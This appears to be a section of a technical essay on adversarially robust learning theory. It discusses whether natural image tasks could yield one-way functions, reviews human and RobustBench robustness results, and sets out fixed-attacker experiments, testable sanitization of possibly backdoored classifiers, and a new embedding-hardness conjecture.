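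A single threshold may give low error or low boundary volume but not both. At least four fifths of thresholds keep both within ten times their averages, but an error of ten times opt_K is too large for agnostic learning. The algorithm therefore chooses three thresholds and cuts the space into at most 25 parallel slabs. It assigns a threshold to each slab so that each threshold gets its proper share of the mistakes and the fragile points.

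Inputs near the 24 cuts can add 19r to the bound on boundary volume, so the proof guarantees nothing unless r is below about 0.05. The polynomial's degree is a worse problem, because at K = 1, ε = 0.1 and r = 0.01 it is about 75,000 even with the most favourable constants the proof allows. A polynomial of degree 100 in 1,000 variables already has about 10¹⁴⁴ coefficients. The running time is polynomial in d for fixed K and ε, but nobody could run the algorithm at this accuracy in high dimensions.

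### Other kinds of data

Some assumption about the data is unavoidable. Lange and colleagues consider data spread evenly over the codewords of an error-correcting code with exponentially many codewords. The neighbourhoods of different codewords don't overlap, so every way of labelling the codewords is robust. Knowing one codeword's label doesn't help predict the others, so a learner that must handle all these labellings needs exponentially many examples.

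Their theorem extends to strongly log-concave distributions, whose density falls off at least as fast as some Gaussian's. But this extension relies on a result about polynomial approximation that Pierre Bizeul and Boaz Klartag announced in September 2026.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, allow any distribution and any set of permitted changes, but limit the classifiers to a class of VC dimension v. They prove that robust learning then needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. If some function in the class has zero robust error, about 60v/ε examples bring the learner's expected robust error down to ε. For v = 10 and ε = 5%, that is about 12,000 examples.

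This result concerns only the number of examples. The learner must repeatedly search the class for the function that makes the fewest robust mistakes on part of its data. The same kind of search slows the defence for classes of low VC dimension.

*Testable sanitization* starts from a finished classifier and makes no assumption about the data. *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry* (Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues, 2026) motivates it with the example of a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications and worries about a hidden backdoor. The bank's algorithm can query the classifier and draw samples of the data. It must either reject the classifier or produce a similar one with small boundary volume, and it must not reject a classifier that is as robust as the seller claims.

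According to Lange and colleagues, the distance at which robustness is guaranteed shrinks by a factor of √d. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so a classifier robust at distance 1 would keep a guarantee only at about 0.018, ignoring constants. Zampetakis and colleagues show that this loss is unavoidable without assumptions about the data, up to logarithmic factors. For Gaussian data, the bank could avoid it by labelling fresh random points with the suspect classifier and training a replacement on them with the 2026 learner. The replacement has boundary volume O(Kr) even if the original was fragile, but it is guaranteed to agree with the original only if the original is close to some function with profile K.

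### Why the hard tasks fall outside the theorem

In the hard tasks built from codes, the data lie on codewords with large empty spaces between them. In the pseudorandom-function task, a 1,000-bit codeword can withstand 125 flips. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, these flips move the input vector by a distance of 22, while the vector has length 32. The boundary between the classes runs through the empty spaces, so the label can depend on the codeword in an arbitrarily complicated way.

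A Gaussian sample in 1,000 dimensions also has a length of about 32, but the data has no comparable gaps. By a classical theorem on Gaussian distributions, no classifier that divides the data evenly has a smaller boundary volume than a halfspace, whose boundary volume is already 95% at r = 2. Any boundary has to cut through the data, and a small K leaves little room for complexity.

One can still hide a pseudorandom function in Gaussian data, for example by applying it to the signs of the 1,000 coordinates. But flipping the sign of any coordinate then changes the label half the time, so K is at least about 400 and the label is robust only to changes well below 0.0025. The 2026 learner would take far longer to learn this target than it would take to search all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sign patterns.

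The 2018 task of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn is closer to the theorem's setting because its data look almost Gaussian to every statistical query learner. But the boundary can pass through gaps between clusters of data along the hidden directions. The theorem doesn't apply to such data, and a statistical query learner, which checks only averages, may be unable to detect the gaps.

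## Whether natural classification tasks meet the theorem's conditions

Researchers deliberately constructed the hard tasks of 2018 and 2019. Degwekar and colleagues asked whether such tasks are likely to arise in practice. They would find it very surprising if a natural task, such as classifying images, yielded public-key encryption or even a one-way function. They therefore suggested one possible, optimistic interpretation of their theorem, which is that if a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient way to learn one also exists, but researchers haven't found it yet.

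The theorem applies to classifying photographs only if some classifier can withstand small changes to them, one fixed attacker can defeat every efficient learner, and an efficient algorithm can generate the data. If the attacker has to adapt to each learner, or if no efficient algorithm can generate the data, a task could be hard without yielding any cryptography. The fact that photographs are unlikely to yield cryptography would then be no reason to expect an efficient learner.

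### Are people robust classifiers?

Degwekar and colleagues say that people seem to be efficient, robust classifiers for natural tasks, though they make some mistakes. Early studies supported this. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 online participants looked at handwritten digits, some of which an attack had altered to fool a neural network. A distortion of at most 14.29% fooled the network on about 97% of the digits, but people could still read the great majority of them.

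*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) describes a similar experiment on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An attack cut a network's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%, but people agreed with only 22.01% of the network's answers on the attacked photographs. That figure may overstate how often the attack fooled people, because some photographs are ambiguous and a person can accept the network's answer without misperceiving anything.

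These attacks were aimed at networks, but a robust classifier must be right on every input in the neighbourhood, including those that would fool a person. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports a search for small changes that make people see a different digit, with the results shown to 40 evaluators. When a change succeeded, networks that were more robust to ordinary attacks tended to agree with people less often. Under Theorem 9.1, an answer is correct if it matches the label of the original input, so a network that sticks to the original digit is right and the people who see a different one are wrong.

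The same thing happens with small colour photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked CIFAR-10 images by changing each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. From a small study of the images that fooled their best network, they estimate that people would classify about 90% of attacked images correctly. The attack changes the rest so much that their labels no longer fit. One attacked horse no longer looks like a horse to people. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that, in an informal test with only two images, an audience consistently took an attacked house for a road and an attacked sea for a mountain.

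Theorem 9.1 also requires 90%, but the two figures measure different things. People saw only one image from each neighbourhood, designed to fool a network, and they might do worse on images designed to fool people. Their mistakes don't rule out a robust classifier, though. If people mistake an altered horse for a deer, a classifier could still work out that the picture started as a horse, provided that no real photograph of a deer lies within the allowed distance of the altered picture. The classifier can also be slow, because the proof of Theorem 9.1 allows slow robust classifiers. So a robust classifier for CIFAR-10 at this distance is plausible, but the human studies do not prove that one exists.

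### What learned classifiers achieve

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers trained to resist attacks. It tests them with AutoAttack, a combination of four attack methods. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 classifiers in the ranking with ordinary ones. The table shows the figures for the most robust classifier in each category.

| Images | Allowed change | Accuracy on untouched images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary classifier on untouched images |
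|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 per colour value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per colour value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 per colour value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The newest classifier in the ranking dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. The ranked classifiers were built with adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it the correct labels of the attacked images.

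The CIFAR-10 result suggests that an average pair of the dataset's classes does not meet the theorem's condition that no efficient learner gets more than 60% of attacked inputs right. The theorem is about two classes, but a ten-class classifier can also choose between two by picking whichever it ranks higher. If its ten-class answer is right throughout a neighbourhood, so is its two-class answer. A learned classifier therefore withstands AutoAttack on at least 75% of images from an average pair. AutoAttack may miss some damaging changes, so the true robust accuracy could be lower, but it would have to miss a great many for any attacker at this distance to hold every learner to 60% on such a pair.

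The theorem's constants are flexible, however. Suppose that some classifier is right on 90% of neighbourhoods and that one fixed attacker holds every efficient learner to at most 75%. The single-draw bound of 82% still gives a contradiction. A permanent gap between 75% and 90% on CIFAR-10 would therefore be large enough to yield a one-way function, if a fixed attacker could cause it.

Closing the gap by making the networks larger looks infeasible. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network to 74% accuracy under AutoAttack with 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Their curves also level off near 90% accuracy, regardless of computing power.

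This is weak evidence that the task is hard in the theorem's sense. The extrapolation covers one training method and one family of networks, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient algorithms and better architectures. Progress since 2018, when the best defended classifier got less than half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images right, also fits the optimistic reading. All CIFAR-10 images are also the same size, and the computation needed at one input length, however large, doesn't show whether that computation grows polynomially or exponentially with the length.

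Robust networks can still classify images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 images. For each image, two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently chose different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

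Part of this result follows from the design. The two classifiers always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them agrees with each person, and the average over all four has to be about 50%, though the design does not force each of the four to be so close to 50%. The figures for 17 other robust classifiers, which played no part in making the images, are more informative. These classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

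The experiment does not measure robust error, because the generated images are not small modifications of particular photographs. It does show that adversarial training has not reproduced human vision. This is consistent with the optimistic reading, which requires only that a learner find some robust classifier, whether or not it works like human vision.

### Training against a fixed attack

A simple test of any proposed universal attacker P on photographs is to train a network on a large labelled collection that P has changed, then measure its accuracy on new photographs that P has also changed. If P is universal, the network's accuracy will stay near chance.

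Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) in effect ran this test in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. Their attack lays a semi-transparent pattern of geometric shapes over a photograph without using the classifier. They took ResNet50, a widely used network, and trained it further for three passes over ImageNet, with one pattern in one colour scheme laid over half of the images. They then tested it on photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, overlaid with a more severe pattern in the same colours.

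ResNet50 did badly without the extra training, even when the pattern was faint, but after it was one of the two models closest to human accuracy. When the pattern was half opaque, the best models misclassified about 13% of the photographs, while the six human participants misclassified less than 7% at every opacity level. A short period of training is thus enough to defeat this attacker. The retrained networks were also robust to new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to new colour schemes. A pattern in new colours is a different fixed attacker, and the theorem's converse allows a different learner for each attacker.

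Older defences failed in a related way. The one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014 calculates once how to change each colour value to increase the network's error, then makes the whole change. The multi-step attack that Madry and colleagues published in 2017 makes smaller changes and recalculates after each. A network can learn to resist the one-step attack but remain defenceless against the multi-step attack, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

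*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at four levels of allowed change to the input.

| Training method | First level | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack with added noise | 22.68% | 14.57% | 10.30% | 0.00% |
| Ten-step attack | 23.78% | 15.61% | 10.93% | 4.13% |

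One-step training does nearly as well at the first three levels but far worse at the fourth. Neither row describes training against a fixed attacker in the theorem's sense, because both methods recalculate their changes to the inputs from the network as it learns. Only the procedure for calculating them stays fixed.

Attacks can also differ in the kind of change they make. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, study a defender who learns of new kinds of attack one at a time. For instance, a network trained to withstand small Euclidean changes may later face an attack that warps the image. They report that training against one kind of attack protects poorly against unseen kinds, and that further training on only the new kind weakens protection against the old one.

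They also prove that, apart from a sampling error, the difference between a network's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the network's output scores. Their method therefore penalises large movements of these scores. On a sequence of attacks that included Euclidean changes, warping and recolouring, it improved accuracy against the worst of them by 5.48%. Such results reveal a serious practical weakness, but they have little bearing on Theorem 9.1, which fixes the set of allowed changes in advance. A defender who expects Euclidean changes but receives a warped image faces a different task from the one in the theorem.

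In these experiments, a learner trained on a fixed attacker's outputs defeats that attacker. The low scores on RobustBench come from attacks that adapt to each classifier, which Theorem 9.1 does not cover. Fragile image classifiers are therefore not evidence that photographs contain a one-way function. Even if photographs contain none, there may be no efficient way to learn a classifier that withstands adaptive attacks.

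The optimistic reading goes further than the theorem on this point. A narrower version is easier to defend. If a natural task has a robust classifier, then for any one efficient attacker fixed in advance, some efficient learner probably does well. The experiment with geometric patterns is consistent with this version. The best theoretical support for the optimistic reading comes from work that doesn't use cryptography, such as the 2026 learner for Gaussian data.

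### Can an efficient algorithm generate natural data?

A camera produces a photograph in a fraction of a second by a physical process. Many computer scientists believe that a computer, possibly a quantum one, can simulate any physical process with at most a polynomial slowdown. If they are right, photographs can be sampled efficiently, at least given the scene in front of the camera.

Image generators provide more practical evidence. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues learned from synthetic images and was then right on 74% of attacked real ones. The generator that Reznik and colleagues used, BigGAN, turns a class and a list of 128 random numbers into an image of 128 by 128 pixels. Given such a generator G and an attacker P, anyone could write down the function from the theorem's proof:

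f(b, z) = P( G(b, z) )

Here b selects a cat or a dog, and z is the list of random numbers. The generated pictures don't follow exactly the distribution of real photographs, but classifying them is itself a samplable task. If this task has a robust classifier and P defeats every efficient learner, one-way functions exist. This largely answers the objection that nobody can sample real photographs. A defender of the optimistic reading can apply the theorem to generated images and rely on the evidence that what a network learns from generated images carries over to real photographs.

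This evidence is limited, though, because a generator might leave out the rare images that make the natural task hard. Bartoldson and colleagues' best generator scores 1.65 on a standard measure of synthetic data quality, where 0 is perfect, and robustness depends on this score.

Natural data is also less obviously efficient to generate if we count the whole history behind it. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce an animal that looks like a cat, and a page of text depends on the history of the language and the life of its author. Simulating that history from the beginning might take far longer than any reasonable polynomial in the size of the image or text. A sampler could have the results of that history built in, as a trained generator does, but it would then cover only one task at one input length, while the theorem needs a procedure that works at every length and picks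 its tasks at random.

The random choice of task is the harder condition to meet, because there is only one natural task of telling cats from dogs. A fixed task that has a fast robust classifier never meets the theorem's condition on learners. If human vision amounts to such a classifier, telling cats from dogs cannot be hard in the theorem's sense.

The theorem could apply to a family of natural tasks, such as learning to recognise a species nobody has seen before, but such a family isn't hard either if people can learn new categories quickly and robustly, because they are then efficient learners. This supports the optimistic conclusion without relying on cryptography. The support is limited, because evolution may have done much of the learning in advance. The theorem counts only the computation needed to run the finished learner, and an engineer may need much more to build one.

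### How surprising would cryptography from photographs be?

Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so a critic can object that the theorem does not show that any particular natural task is easy.

The objection is logically correct, but the optimistic reading depends on the particular function that the proof builds from the task and the attacker. If the task meets the other conditions, it can be no more likely to be hard than this function is to be one-way (at least weakly one-way, which is enough). Someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance that inverting f(b, z) for cats and dogs is infeasible can therefore assign at most a 5% chance to the task being hard. A critic has to argue that this particular function is more likely than that to be one-way, and the existence of other one-way functions is not enough to show it.

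Several standard candidates for one-way functions come from problems that nobody invented for cryptography, such as factoring and decoding noisy codewords, which suggests that this kind of hardness is not so rare. Public-key encryption has fewer candidates, so getting it from a natural task would be more surprising. It would also require a secret robust classifier, which natural tasks do not supply.

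Machine learning has also led cryptographers to a new hard problem, described in *Cryptography and AI*, slides for a talk by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who helped prove the 2019 theorem. The problem concerns embeddings, which turn an image into a short list of numbers so that similar images get nearby lists. Apple's 2021 NeuralHash system, for example, was designed to compare the lists for pictures on a phone with those in a database. An attacker might alter a picture slightly so that its list moves far away, or find an unrelated picture with nearly the same list.

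A simple embedding multiplies an input of n numbers by a random matrix A with m rows, where m is smaller than n. It nearly preserves distances between inputs chosen without looking at A. But anyone who knows A can find a nonzero x with Ax = 0, and adding x to an input doesn't change the output. In 2025, Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan blocked this attack by restricting the numbers in each input to whole numbers from −b to b. They conjecture that an efficient attacker then cannot find inputs whose distance shrinks by more than a certain factor, even though such inputs exist. Under this conjecture, the ratio between the greatest stretching and the greatest shrinking that an attacker can find is at most about bn/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. With b = 1, n = 10,000 and m = 1,000, that is about 10.

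According to the slides, standard cryptographic assumptions, including those about lattices, are not enough for this result. A practical question about robustness therefore produced a new candidate for a hard problem. However, it is not an example of Theorem 9.1, because the theorem needs learning a defence to be hard, and here the hard task is finding an attack. The hardness also comes from the random matrix, which a designer chooses, rather than from a natural collection of images.

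A natural task that met all the theorem's conditions would be more remarkable than an artificial one, because the hard problem would come from the data themselves. The theorem matters in practice because anyone who claims to have found such a task must publish the sampler and the attacker, and cryptographers can then try to invert the resulting function, as they would with any other candidate one-way function.

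### Ciphertexts in natural data

Real data already include some cryptography, such as the encrypted messages and hashes (short fingerprints of files or passwords, computed by functions meant to be hard to invert) found in large collections of internet text. Some of this material closely resembles the 2019 task with a pseudorandom function. One example would be an encrypted television broadcast with an unencrypted header, labelled "sport" or "film", and an error-correcting code that protects the encrypted part. The header corresponds to the giveaway bit, and a subscriber's key makes robust classification possible. Once an attacker has overwritten the header, a learner without the key can only guess, if the cipher is secure and nothing else, such as the programme's length, reveals the answer.

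Such samples need not be common. Suppose they make up 1% of a collection and learners are perfect on the other 99%. The best efficient learner is then right on 99.5% of attacked inputs, and a classifier with all the keys is right on 100%. The version of the proof that takes a majority vote over many preimages works for any constant gap, so a gap of half a percentage point is enough to give a one-way function. Taken literally, the claim that every natural task with a robust classifier has an efficient learner is therefore false if ordinary encryption is secure and the collection counts as natural.

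Degwekar and colleagues can fairly reply that the theorem would only recover a one-way function that the cipher's designers had already put into the data, which would surprise nobody. Their argument concerns tasks like recognising animals, where no one has tried to hide the label. But the type of data alone doesn't separate the two cases, because a photograph can show a QR code, which has error correction built in and can contain an encrypted message.
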